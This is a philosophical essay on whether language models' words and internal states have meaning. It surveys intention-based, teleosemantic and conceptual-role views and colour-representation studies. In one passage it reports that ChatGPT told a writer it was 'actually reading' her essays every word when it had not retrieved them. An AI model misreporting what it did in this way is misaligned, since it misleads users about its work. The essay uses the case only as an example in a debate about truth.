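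Another reply appeals to conceptual role, the pattern of inferences that links a word to others. On this view, "and" means what it does because one may infer "A and B" from A and B, and either of them from "A and B". If a model's outputs conform to these rules, its "and" means *and*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with high and low voltages in place of true and false sentences. They argue that "and" expresses conjunction only if it joins things that already have content, and they think they have shown that a model's sentences have none. Someone who thinks that other words also get their meaning from inferences will not accept that the sentences lack content.

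### Reading as pretence

Even if the sentence about the bank meant nothing, it seemed meaningful and helped the visitor find the steps. To explain this, Hattiangadi and Schoubye borrow Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail through sand happens to look like an English sentence. A passer-by will automatically read the trail, while agreeing that it has no meaning. The reader pretends that a competent speaker produced it, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result *ersatz* meaning. When we read chatbot output, we choose the interpretation that would be relevant and would teach us most. The visitor had asked about sitting outdoors, so the obvious interpretation of "bank" was the riverside.

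*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for a similar tendency. People perceive a mind behind text that resembles human communication, just as they see faces in clouds. This explains why chatbot output can seem to come from a thinker, but it leaves open whether the words mean anything.

Pretence also does not explain why the steps were there, since nobody would rely on directions from an ant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a further explanation, and they can say that the people who wrote the training texts knew about the river, and that training made the model's outputs depend on patterns in what those people wrote. Something can carry information without having a literal meaning, as tree rings carry information about dry years. So the usefulness of chatbots does not refute the view that their outputs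 are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view that a chatbot's words have no meaning makes it awkward to criticise what chatbots say. The writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked whether it was actually reading them. It replied, in part, "I am actually reading them—every word", but Stone and Stojnić report that the system had not retrieved the essays. They want to call the sentence false, which requires it to have a meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say only that it is false on its most natural interpretation. This is clumsy but coherent, and I don't think the awkwardness alone shows that their view is wrong.

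A model might pass on meaning from its training texts, as a photocopier passes on the meaning of a page. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because it preserves what Carson wrote, but the sentence about the bank isn't a copy of anyone's. They also imagine a community whose texts have the same statistical patterns as English but whose words mean very different things. A model trained on those texts would learn the same weights and give the same outputs, so they conclude that meaning makes no difference to what a model produces. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept this because, on their view, the histories of words help determine what they refer to, so identical outputs could have different meanings in the two communities.

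### Words that belong to a practice

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) thinks it is a mistake to look for the meaning of a model's words in its mind. He accepts that a model trained only to predict words probably has no mental states with content, and he doubts that fine-tuning, a comparatively minor stage, changes this. But words, unlike thoughts, depend on an existing system that other people maintain. Speakers' intentions may have been necessary to establish the conventions of English without being necessary every time someone follows them.

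Grindrod takes his first model for this from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A *naming practice* is the body of information that a community associates with a name. Its *producers* deal directly with the thing named and can add to the information, while its *consumers* use the name by storing information that others supply. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of all the names they use. As evidence that they store the relevant information, he cites promising results from models that sorted names in a text into people, places and organisations without special training for the task. On this view, Parisians who cross the Pont Neuf are producers of its naming practice, and the chatbot can use the name because they keep the practice going.

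Evans required a speaker to show an intention to take part in a particular practice, mainly to settle which of several things a shared name refers to. Grindrod leaves this requirement out and suggests that later events, such as how the conversation continues, might settle this instead. If the visitor next asks whether the steps get wet, this helps to settle that the sentence was about the riverside. But it would be odd if the sentence had no settled meaning until the visitor replied, and odder if it never got one because the visitor never replied.

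Grindrod also draws on Ruth Millikan's account of what words are for, in which a word or grammatical form survives because both speakers and hearers benefit from the response it tends to produce. Statements survive because they tend to give hearers true beliefs. A particular statement has that function if this history helps explain why someone or something produced it, whatever was going on in the producer's mind. The history plays no part in explaining the ant's trail. Grindrod says the same of a simple program that picks each word by looking only at the one before. He thinks a large language model is different because its training made it sensitive to the reasons people have for using words. But many possible models lie between the two, and it is unclear at what point their words would begin to mean something. He also concedes that words such as "that" remain a problem, because theories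 that explain what they refer to without appealing to intentions often rely on gestures, intonation or what is in view, and a text model has little or no access to these.

### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić go further and deny that a speaker's intentions settle literal meaning even for people. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says, by a slip of the tongue, "Rats belong to the family felidae." She would lose the point in a quiz because her sentence is false. If it is false, it has a meaning, and "rats" in it means rats even though she didn't intend to use that word.

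On Stone and Stojnić's view, which word someone utters depends on which item her brain's speech machinery selects and on the history that brought the item to her. The "racket" of tennis goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the "racket" that means noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. In the example of Sita's bat, her speech machinery selected the word for the animal, which explains why what she said was false without appealing to her intention. The two theories differ on the slip about rats, which favours Stone and Stojnić's. But someone who makes such a slip still intends to speak English, and has used words as intended all her life. The case shows that a word can keep its meaning when the intention to use it is missing on one occasion. Extending this to a system that never has any intentions requires further argument.

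Stone and Stojnić identify which word a chatbot has used by the internal states that led to it. Training pushes the vectors for some occurrences of "racket" towards predicting "tennis" and "serve", and others towards "din" and "banging". The model's vocabulary may contain only one token for "bank", so its choice of that token does not by itself show which of the two words spelled that way it used. But the states behind the choice might be associated with "river" and "bridge" or with "loan" and "account", and researchers could in principle check which. If they are associated with "river", the chatbot used the word for a riverside.

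Stone and Stojnić argue that pronouns follow rules of language. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers take this to be a mistake, as though "her" stood for Reagan, even though the writer obviously meant Thatcher. Their explanation is that when two clauses are parallel, a pronoun stands for whatever has the same grammatical position in the first clause. By this rule, "it is quiet at noon" is about the bank, which is the subject of the first clause, and a noisy bridge would not make it false. But some sentences allow more than one structure. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Stanley if the second clause describes a parallel event, and Phil if it describes a result of the first. If the speaker's intention doesn't determine the structure, then presumably the process that produced the sentence has to.

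### Intentions at one remove

Someone who thinks that meaning needs intentions can also look for them in the people around the machine. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* asks whether a model's words refer to anything, setting aside what the model intends. It contrasts a person who says "Kripke was a philosopher" with a random letter generator that produces the same string. In Koch's view, the generator's output isn't even an English sentence. His later paper, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, argues that Kripke required an intention only to ensure that a speaker continues an existing use of a name. A model's design can ensure this instead, because engineers build the model to use words as its training texts do. This account works well for a name like "Pont Neuf", but less well if a user asks the chatbot to name an aardvark and it suggests "Napoleon", since from then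 on the name no longer refers to the emperor.

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, objects that training uses texts only as data about sequences of words, much as one might count the occurrences of "and" in books of philosophy. But he thinks the designers' intentions can still give the outputs meaning. He imagines that he and his son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account, and their bank sends an automatic "Message for SAMUEL". The name refers to only one of them, though nobody at the bank is thinking of either. The right Samuel filled in a form, the bank set up a system for writing to its customers, and their shared purposes fix the reference. Likewise, a thermostat can display a truth about the temperature because people designed it to. Wheeler holds that ChatGPT's designers built it to give true and relevant answers, and that its words mean something because the designers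 succeeded. In his view, an accidental duplicate that nobody had trained on human writing would not state truths.

Stone and Stojnić reply that designers determine much less about a chatbot's output. The bank's system has a customer record and the thermostat has a sensor, and in both cases someone designed the link between the data and the words. No engineer linked the chatbot's sentence to a riverside. I think this is right about particular words, but people's general intentions may still help to choose between their meanings. The company wanted relevant answers and the visitor wanted somewhere to sit outdoors, which together favour the riverside. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye seem to allow for this when they say that "tall" in an output is indeterminate unless it takes its meaning from a user's earlier prompt. If a model running unattended produces the same sentence without anyone having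 asked, only the designers' general wish for true and relevant text remains, and that doesn't determine which kind of bank is meant.

Leighton thinks these verdicts mostly reflect people's theories of meaning rather than disagreements about what models do. That is largely true, but slips of the tongue are evidence about which theory is right for people, and they count against the claim that every meaningful word needs its own intention. The case that a chatbot's words mean something is strongest for names and ordinary unambiguous words, and weaker where something must select one of several readings.

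None of these arguments for meaningful output requires the model to have thoughts. Stone and Stojnić would say that even a mindless program that stitches together passages from other texts produces meaningful output. Millière and Buckner add in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that even if a model's words refer to things, it doesn't follow that the model intends to assert or persuade. So the visitor may have received a true English sentence about the bank of the Seine from a system that has no representation of the river.

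## The view that training can give states their content

When the chatbot recommended the bank below the Pont Neuf, some state inside it helped to produce the word "bank". Whether that state was about a real riverside depends on what gives any state its content. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes naturalists as hoping to answer this question from the natural facts. The best-developed attempt is *teleosemantics*, a family of theories on which a state's content depends on the function it was selected to perform. Evolution and learning do the selecting in animals, and training might do it in a language model.

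### From information to function

Smoke carries information about fire whether or not anyone is there to notice it. Fred Dretske, who made this relation the basis of a theory of content in 1981, defined it strictly. As Goldstein and Levinstein report the definition, a state *s* carries the information that *p* if and only if, given certain background conditions, *p* is certain once *s* has occurred:

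$$P(p \mid s) = 1$$

If a frog's visual state carries the information that a fly is present only when a fly is certainly present, the state can't be mistaken, because a state that occurs without a fly carries no information about flies. Other philosophers require only that the state make a fly more probable, so it can sometimes occur without one. But this looser definition gives no reason to call those occasions mistakes. The state might raise the probability of a fly a great deal and the probability of a passing shadow a little, but that difference doesn't make it an error when a shadow causes the state.

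Dretske's own solution to the Disjunction Problem was that a mental state represents that *p* if it carried the information that *p* at the end of the period in which the subject learned it. After that, the state can occur when *p* is false, and so be wrong. But learning seldom eliminates every error, so the problem returns. If a child still sometimes mistook a fox for a dog when the lessons stopped, the child's state would represent "dog or fox".

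Later theories replace the perfect learning period with a *function*. On the usual account, a thing's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why things of that kind are still around. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept earlier animals alive, so a heart that thumps without pumping has failed. Similarly, the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges persisted because information about edges helped animals to find food, among other things. In the Kanizsa illusion, three notched discs make people see a triangle that nobody has drawn, and some of these cells fire although there is no edge. The cells have then failed to perform their function, which is an error whether or not anyone interprets it as one.

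The main versions differ over which functions determine a state's content. For Ruth Millikan, the relevant function belongs to the part of the system that uses the state, and the content is the condition that had to hold for that use to succeed in the way that explains its survival. For Karen Neander, the function belongs to the part that produces the state, and the content is what that part has the function of responding to. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), allows learning from feedback to confer functions as well as natural selection, so an individual can acquire new ones during its life. Applying the view to language models requires something like Shea's extension, because the models did not evolve by natural selection.

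All these theories require that something use the state. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that they take an organised system of use for granted, so they can explain what a state represents within such a system but not how systems that represent came to exist. In a language model, the later layers are the obvious users of what the earlier layers compute. A researcher who can read the name of a capital from a model's activations has shown that the information is there, but would still have to show that the later layers use it.

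### What the frog's state is about

A frog will snap at a fly, a BB pellet, or any other small, dark, moving object. Frogs whose visual states led them to flies were able to eat and reproduce, so those states have a function, but it is unclear exactly what they represent.

In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was an insect that a frog could eat. As with rabbits and their undetached parts, the history doesn't seem to settle whether the frog's state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Millikan says it means food, because the frog's stomach can only use the snap if it brings in food. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error. Neander, in her later work, says it means small dark moving thing, because that is what the frog's visual system responds to and what neuroscientists mention when they explain how it works. On her view,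 the frog sees the pellet correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. So two leading teleosemanticists disagree about whether the frog has made a mistake, which is awkward for a theory whose main attraction was its account of mistakes.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries are misguided once one treats a theory of content as a scientific theory, meant to explain what a system does. This is reasonable for the frog, since a biologist can explain its behaviour with either description. The choice matters far more for a language model, where the dispute is over whether the model represents the capital of Australia, what people write after the words "the capital of Australia is", or neither.

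### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact copy of him. The copy greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. It has no history of selection or learning, so on a teleosemantic theory its states are about nothing, even though it behaves as Davidson would. Many philosophers think this shows that the theory is wrong.

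Teleosemanticists usually accept the result. They say their theory explains actual creatures, whose parts have histories, and that intuitions about an accident that never happens should not count for much against it. The copy would also begin to acquire functions as soon as it started to learn.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that the states of a "Swamp LLM" have content. This is a network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. Even a short period of fine-tuning, however, would start to give its states content. They then compare two models with the same weights, one that went through pretraining and fine-tuning and one that went through pretraining only and reached those weights by luck. On their view, the second model has whatever content pretraining can give it but lacks the content that the first owes to fine-tuning.

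These verdicts are consistent, but they limit what content can explain. The twins give the same answers to every prompt and react in the same way to every experiment, so nobody could tell by examining them which one represents more. Content therefore explains nothing about what a model will do next that the weights don't already explain. A teleosemanticist can reply that content explains why the mechanism exists and why its successes are not a coincidence. But then anyone who wants to know whether a model represents Paris has to study how developers trained it as well as what it does.

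### Two conditions

The published version of "The Vector Grounding Problem", which appeared in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026, draws on all three theorists. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a system's states are referentially grounded when they meet two conditions:

- an *information* condition: the states stand in suitable causal-informational relations to the world;
- a *selection* condition: a history of selection has given them the function of carrying this information.

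A text-only model is linked to Paris through the people who wrote its training texts, but people are often linked to things indirectly too. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any and learned about it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the model as one more link in such a chain. Grindrod agrees that these indirect causal links are no different from many of our own.

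*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It argues that models have access to the truth only through the people who supply texts and ratings, and people can distort it, so there is no guarantee that a model represents the world. Requiring a guarantee is too strict, because a false rumour about Paris is still about Paris, and people often rely on reports that they can't check. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede the stronger point against the comparison, that a model depends on other people's reports for *everything*, while someone who has never seen uranium has at least handled metal.

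The selection condition is harder to meet because pretraining rewards only token prediction, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call the model's *proximate* function. They argue that a model can also have an *ultimate* function, a further task that it performs by predicting tokens, much as a heart moves blood by contracting. If that task is to describe the world correctly, the states that help the model do this can have the function of carrying information about the world.

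### Training for accuracy

Their main argument starts from fine-tuning. In direct preference optimisation, developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, and judges mark the better reply in each pair. Training then makes the preferred reply more probable and the other less so, while keeping the model fairly close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the judges care only about truth, and one reply names Canberra as Australia's capital while the other names Sydney. The judges pick Canberra, and training strengthens whatever internal states led to that reply.

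When this is repeated over many thousands of questions, the states that survive tend to be those that carry correct information about what the questions are about, and they survive because they carry it. The model now has a standard of success that depends on facts about Australia. If it later answers "Sydney", the state responsible has failed at the task for which training kept it, and that would make the answer the model's own error as well as a disappointment to its users. Goldstein and Levinstein also hold that language model training meets the teleosemantic demand for selection.

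The argument doesn't require a reliable model, because a state can have the function of tracking the facts and often fail at it, just as a weak heart still has the function of pumping blood. The argument can also rest on ratings for helpfulness as well as truth, since both depend on facts outside the text. For example, advice about a dripping tap is helpful only if it stops the drip.

Grindrod doubts that a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning can give a model's states content, when pretraining is what makes the models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. They are right, since an edge detector has content but can do very little. They also observe that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do since they first circulated their paper in April 2023, so "marginal" no longer describes it well.

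The reply leaves open how far the selection extends. By the time fine-tuning begins, the model already has states for thousands of places, and judges see answers about only some of them. If no judge saw a question about Tuvalu, it is unclear whether training kept the model's state for Tuvalu's capital because of the information it carries about Tuvalu. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to the subjects on which fine-tuning stressed accuracy. A more generous view is that fine-tuning selects a general mechanism for recalling facts, which then has the same function for Tuvalu as for Australia, just as the frog's detector works for flies that no frog has met before. Which view is right depends on what fine-tuning changes inside the network, which is an empirical question.

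### Whether prediction is enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models that have only gone through pretraining. They argue that there are vastly more ways of describing situations than there are situations. A network could memorise sentences one by one, or it could learn the much smaller set of facts the sentences depend on. A single state corresponding to the side of the Seine a building stands on would help to predict every sentence about walking there, so a network with a limited number of weights benefits from having it. If the network keeps the state because of this benefit, the state has the function of tracking where the building is. Their best evidence comes from models trained on records of board games, where strict rules tie each move to the position on the board. They expect the argument to work only in limited areas, because ordinary writing has few such rules.

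They also suggest that a prompt can create a temporary function. If a prompt gives a pretrained model a few colour words with numerical codes for the colours, whether the model's next code is correct depends on the colour. They think the model in effect solves a small optimisation problem during the forward pass, which favours activations that suit the task. This is the weakest part of the case. The weights do not change, and no state persists because it succeeded earlier, so it is doubtful that anything has been selected in the sense the theory needs.

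A common falsehood shows what is at stake in the choice of function. Suppose that "The capital of Australia is" occurs in 1,000 training texts, and that 700 of them continue with "Sydney" and 300 with "Canberra". A model gives "Sydney" the probability *q* and "Canberra" the rest. Its average loss on these texts is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1 - q)$$

The loss is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it is 0.61. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 would do very well by the standard of truth, but its loss would be 3.23. So on these texts, pretraining pushes the model away from the right answer and towards *q* = 0.7.

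An internal state leads the model to give "Sydney" a probability of 0.7. If the state's function is to help predict text, it correctly represents "Sydney" as the next word in about seven texts out of ten. If its function is to help give true answers, the same state, with the same weights and activations, wrongly represents Sydney as probably the capital of Australia.

This treats all the texts alike, which makes pretraining look worse than it need be. Suppose that the 300 correct texts are atlases and encyclopedias and the 700 others are casual chat. A model that can distinguish the two kinds can bring its loss close to zero by predicting "Canberra" in the atlas and "Sydney" in the chat. It must then store the right answer somewhere, even though most of its texts are wrong. But this leaves open whether the stored state represents the capital of Australia or what careful writers call the capital.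 The two almost always coincide in the training texts, as flies and small dark moving things do in the frog's pond, so selection for tracking one was also selection for tracking the other.

### Alien contents, and what has them

In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a model's contents are partly or wholly alien. Models have very different training histories and standards of success from ours, so their states may track features that matter for prediction or reward without dividing the world up as people do. The state behind "Canberra" might track something between a fact about Australia and a fact about careful writing, for which English has no word. Alien content would make the frog problem less serious, because nobody would have to choose between two human concepts. It would also weaken the case that the state behind a model's output of "Canberra"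 has the content a reader would expect.

Coelho Mollo and Millière add that in an agent, the content might belong to the base model, a planning module, a loop of tool use that lasts for hours, or the whole assembly. An agent might look in an atlas, write "Canberra" in a file and read the file back an hour later. Training selected the states of the base model, but the atlas's writers gave its text a meaning, and an engineer may have put the whole assembly together last week, with no further training. A theory based on selection explains little about such a recent combination. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may get their contents from different histories. They think that any theory that suits artificial networks should still separate content from mere correlation, explain error, identify the states that have the content, and help to predict what happens when researchers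 alter those states.

### Facts or beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to argue against the claim that models represent the world. According to the paper, current models have serious difficulty meeting the selection condition. It concludes that a pretrained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the *beliefs* that people express in texts and in their ratings of the model's output.

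The Australian example shows why this is a serious challenge. If most of the judges also think that Sydney is the capital, fine-tuning will reward "Sydney". A state then survives because it matches what the judges believe, and Australia itself matters only through its effect on them. When judges are well informed, fact and belief coincide, so it is hard to say which one training selects for. The two can be told apart only when the judges are mistaken, and in those cases the reward follows the belief, which favours the view that training selects for belief.

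A defender of the fine-tuning argument can try to extend the explanation to how developers select the judges. Developers choose judges who know the subject, let them look things up, and would replace those who kept getting the facts wrong. The purpose of the arrangement is then truth, and matching the judges' beliefs is a means to it. This helps only to the extent that somebody checks the judges against the facts.

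A better reply is available for mathematics and programming, where software often replaces the judges. Whether a program passes its tests does not depend on what anybody thinks of it, although a person usually chose the tests. States that survive this kind of training can hardly have been selected only for matching human beliefs. But no such test exists for most facts about cities and rivers, so the challenge still applies to states about them.

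The challenge is also less sceptical than it first seems. A person's belief about Australia isn't a piece of text, so a model that represents human beliefs already represents something beyond language. The paper also argues that a system can have cognitive competence relevant to the world without being directed at the world, at least in the case of understanding. Its challenge is about what models represent, and is compatible with their having a good deal of ability.

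### A borrowed link to the world

Cojocariu accepts that training involves real selection but objects that raters, rather than the world, do the selecting. A frog's environment provides the fly, causes the visual state and penalises error, because a frog whose detector misfires goes hungry. In a language model's training, different things fill these roles. The model receives text, raters set its standard of success, and its task is to produce acceptable language. A rater who knows about fire judges an answer about fire, and the model receives that judgement only as a single number, the reward. Cojocariu concludes that the model's only link to the world is derived from the rater's.

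The fact that the standard is borrowed does not prove much by itself. When a police dog learns to find explosives, its handler decides when to reward it, based on where he knows he hid the sample. The dog has no interest of its own in explosives, yet its training gives it a state that indicates them, and the state can be wrong. Unlike the model, however, the dog has contact with the sample, and Cojocariu's objection is strongest on this point.

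Cojocariu distinguishes causal *ancestry* from causal *coupling*. The frog is coupled to the fly, since the firing stops when someone takes the fly away. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's weights, but no fire controls its current states. Cojocariu imagines settlers who bring a model trained on Earth to Mars. The settlers soon associate "heavy" with weaker gravity and "outside" with lethal vacuum. The model, which Cojocariu calls a map of Earth carried to Mars, will keep suggesting stepping outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on what the settlers write.

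But a map of Earth taken to Mars is still a map of Earth. The advice about fresh air is out of date, and only something with content can be out of date. Similarly, if someone believes that a restaurant is open when it closed last week, the belief is still about the restaurant. The Mars story does show that the model, left to itself, cannot find out that things have changed.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, treats the ability to detect and repair new errors as a separate matter from content. A model trained on text can inherit the effects of corrections that people made in the past, because those corrections shaped what they wrote. But repairing a new error requires a live route by which the discrepancy can reach the system and improve its output. For example, a calibrated instrument may report "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", and a text-only model may produce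 the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but only the instrument's output would have been different if the sample had contained a different amount of lead. A model that runs its own code and reads the error message has a live route for correcting the code, but not for measuring lead.

This is the best way to take Cojocariu's distinction between ancestry and coupling. It describes a real weakness of text-only models, but the weakness concerns how well they can keep up with the truth. Cojocariu can still insist that a system must be coupled to something before any of its states can have content, and that people who learn about uranium at second hand meet this requirement through the rest of their lives. The uranium example doesn't refute that stronger claim, because every human being is coupled to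 something. But Cojocariu needs an argument for it beyond the fact that teleosemantics was developed for animals like frogs.

### Functions from designers and users

A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, proposes to drop the history of training altogether. It starts from the fact that AI systems are artefacts, which people make and use for purposes. A system's *deployment function* is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has that function even if its training rewarded only prediction. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's purpose.

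One objection is that engineers don't know what most of the components do, so they can hardly intend them to do it. The abstract's reply is the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but forming them was still the minerals' function because it contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

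If the pretrained model from the Australian example is used in a quiz game, the state that favours "Sydney" is immediately wrong, without any fine-tuning. The Swamp LLM would also gain contents as soon as someone used it for a task. According to the abstract, this fits the practice of researchers who look inside models. They mostly want to know why a system fails at its present job, which may differ from what training rewarded.

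A drawback of the proposal is that content varies with use. The same state can be in error when a student asks the model for help with geography homework, but not when a novelist uses it to write dialogue for a character who knows little geography. It can also be hard to tell what purpose the makers have in mind. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* also gives the makers a central role, but argues that a model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that the makers construct, and does not directly represent the world. If a company wants its chatbot both to be truthful and to sound right, those aims give some support to both views.

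Content that comes from deployment functions is derived, because derived intentionality includes aboutness that a state has only because someone *uses* it in a certain way. Moving the model from the quiz game to the novelist's desk changes what counts as an error, just as moving the drinks machine to Panama did. This content still differs from that of ink on a page, because nobody has to interpret the internal state or even know that it exists. The proposal may give interpretability researchers all they need, but it does not give the model any aboutness of its own. It is also no longer an attempt to explain intentionality from scratch, since it starts from people's intentions.

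Content that comes from training need not depend on interpreters, even though engineers choose what training rewards. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish how a state came to have its content from whether it now has that content independently of interpreters. Breeders wanted dogs that would herd sheep, which partly explains why sheepdogs notice a straying sheep as they do, but the dogs would notice it in the same way if every breeder lost interest. Similarly, what training selected a state for is a fact about the past that no later user can change.

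This answer works well when software does the checking. It works less well with human raters, because a rater rewards "Canberra" only after reading it as an English word for a city, so each reward depends on someone's interpretation. But adults also interpret a small child's unclear noise as "duck" and respond with delight, and hardly anyone concludes that the child's later thoughts about ducks have only derived content.

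## The view that structure and inference give meaning

If training history determines content, two identical models can differ in what they represent. Those who find this hard to accept can instead explain content by how a system's states relate to each other now. According to *conceptual role semantics*, a state gets its meaning from its place in a network of states: which ones lead to it, which ones it leads to, and what the system infers from it. Similarly, if chess players replace a missing bishop with a bottle cap, the cap is a bishop because of how they move it.

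The philosopher Ned Block used the equation *f* = *ma* to illustrate this view. Anyone who knows how force, mass and acceleration constrain each other knows much of what the three terms mean, even though the equation doesn't exactly define them. Most people can't say what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about the equation still have meaning. Block located conceptual roles mainly inside the thinker, and allowed for a second factor that links thoughts to the world.

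Robert Brandom locates the inferences that give words their meaning in a public practice. Someone who says "This is red" is committed to its being coloured, may not add that it is green all over, and can be asked for reasons. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things lacks the concept because it does not grasp what follows from something's being red. On Block's version of the view, a language model's activations matter most, while on Brandom's it also matters whether the model can take on commitments that others hold it to.

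### Meaning without reference

The best-known application of this view to language models is *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022). Piantadosi and Hill object that the octopus story assumes that reference determines meaning. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine could exist, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion that nobody has built. Even a word for an ordinary object is less tied to its referents than it seems. Postage stamps could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or, for intelligent ants, consist of pheromones. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so acquaintance with them can't fix the concept. The cases share a role, in which you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter, and then someone delivers the letter. When credit cards arrived, people knew at once that they could buy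 stamps with them.

A model that finds it probable that people affix stamps to letters has learned part of the conceptual role of "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can tell which meanings a system has only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture, training data or objective. They think text is good evidence about conceptual roles because human concepts produced it, much as the moon's motion is evidence about gravity. They don't claim that models have everything people have. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and point out that "water" meant something before anyone knew that water was H₂O.

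These examples show that a word can be meaningful without a referent of its own, but not that an entire vocabulary could be. People understand "perpetual motion machine" because they understand "motion" and "machine", which do apply to things. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth raises a further difficulty. On this imaginary planet, a different liquid fills the lakes, and people who know no chemistry use the word "water" just as we do. They draw the same inferences as we do, but their word refers to their liquid. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some words. "Paris" is surely one of them, so their argument supports the claim that a model has some of the meaning of "Paris", but doesn't show that any of the model's states is about the city.

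*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the conceptual-role argument among the main replies to sceptics. It also reports a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In another reply it describes, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues that the question is ultimately empirical, and that researchers should find out whether the models' representations have the structure that contact with the world would give them.

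### How a map represents a city

A street map of Paris has a referent, and the relations among its marks help to give it one. If one dot lies between two others, the corresponding station lies between two others in the city. Structural theories extend this to the mind. A set of states represents some domain at least partly because there is a *structural correspondence* between them, a way *f* of assigning things to states that preserves a relation:

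$$R(a,b) \iff S(f(a), f(b))$$

Here *R* relates states and *S* relates things, and the two can be different kinds of relation. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell fires mainly when the rat is in a certain place, and cells for adjacent places strongly excite each other. On several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short route to a goal before the rat moves.

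In a language model, the relation between states might be the closeness of vectors. If vectors for colour words lay close together whenever the colours looked alike, the model would have something like a map of colour, even though it had never received visual input.

### The geometry of colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested this with a data set in which 51 English speakers named each of 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common colour terms, they averaged the positions of the chips with that name in CIELAB, a space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They then put each term into 366 plain sentences, such as "the skirt is red" and "I have a red skirt", ran these through BERT and two similar text-only models, and averaged the resulting vectors.

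They measured agreement between the two spaces with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the spaces rank all the similarities in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. BERT's best layer scored 0.24. Roughly, if you pick a colour and ask which of two others is more like it, BERT's vectors agree with human vision 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correspondence was weak but real, since the correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. FastText, a simpler method that gives each word a single fixed vector, scored almost as high, at 0.23.

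In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed models what some colour and direction words refer to and tested whether they could work out others. The colour prompts paired names with numerical codes for the amounts of red, green and blue light. Each prompt contained six basic colours and 57 shades from one region, such as the reds, and the model then had to name a colour from another region, such as navy blue. For directions, the prompt showed grids of zeros with a single 1, labelled "north" or "east", and the model had to label grids for "south" and "west".

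GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, gave a correct answer among its three for 34% of the new colours and 60% of the new compass directions, compared with 19% and 21% for the largest GPT-2 model. *Representation in large language models* (2025) suggests that the colour score may be too low, because "wine" did not count as correct for "dark red".

GPT-3 might have memorised tables of colour codes from the web. To check this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, so that "red" went with another colour's code while the relations between colours stayed the same. GPT-3 did just as well, scoring 36% for colours and 61% in a similar test with directions. When they assigned the names at random, its scores fell to 13% and 9%. GPT-3 was evidently using relations it had learned from text.

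### Text and pictures

Later studies compared text-only models with models trained on images. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024) looked for a single rotation that would map image vectors onto word vectors. They tested whether a rotation fitted on some concepts, such as apples and bananas, would also place the vector for pictures of lemons near the vector for the word "lemon". They fitted it on 70% of nearly 6,000 concepts and tested it on the rest, with about 79,000 words as possible answers. For the best pair of models, a correct word was among the nearest 100 for 64% of the test concepts and among the nearest ten for about a third. Their baselines scored below 1%.

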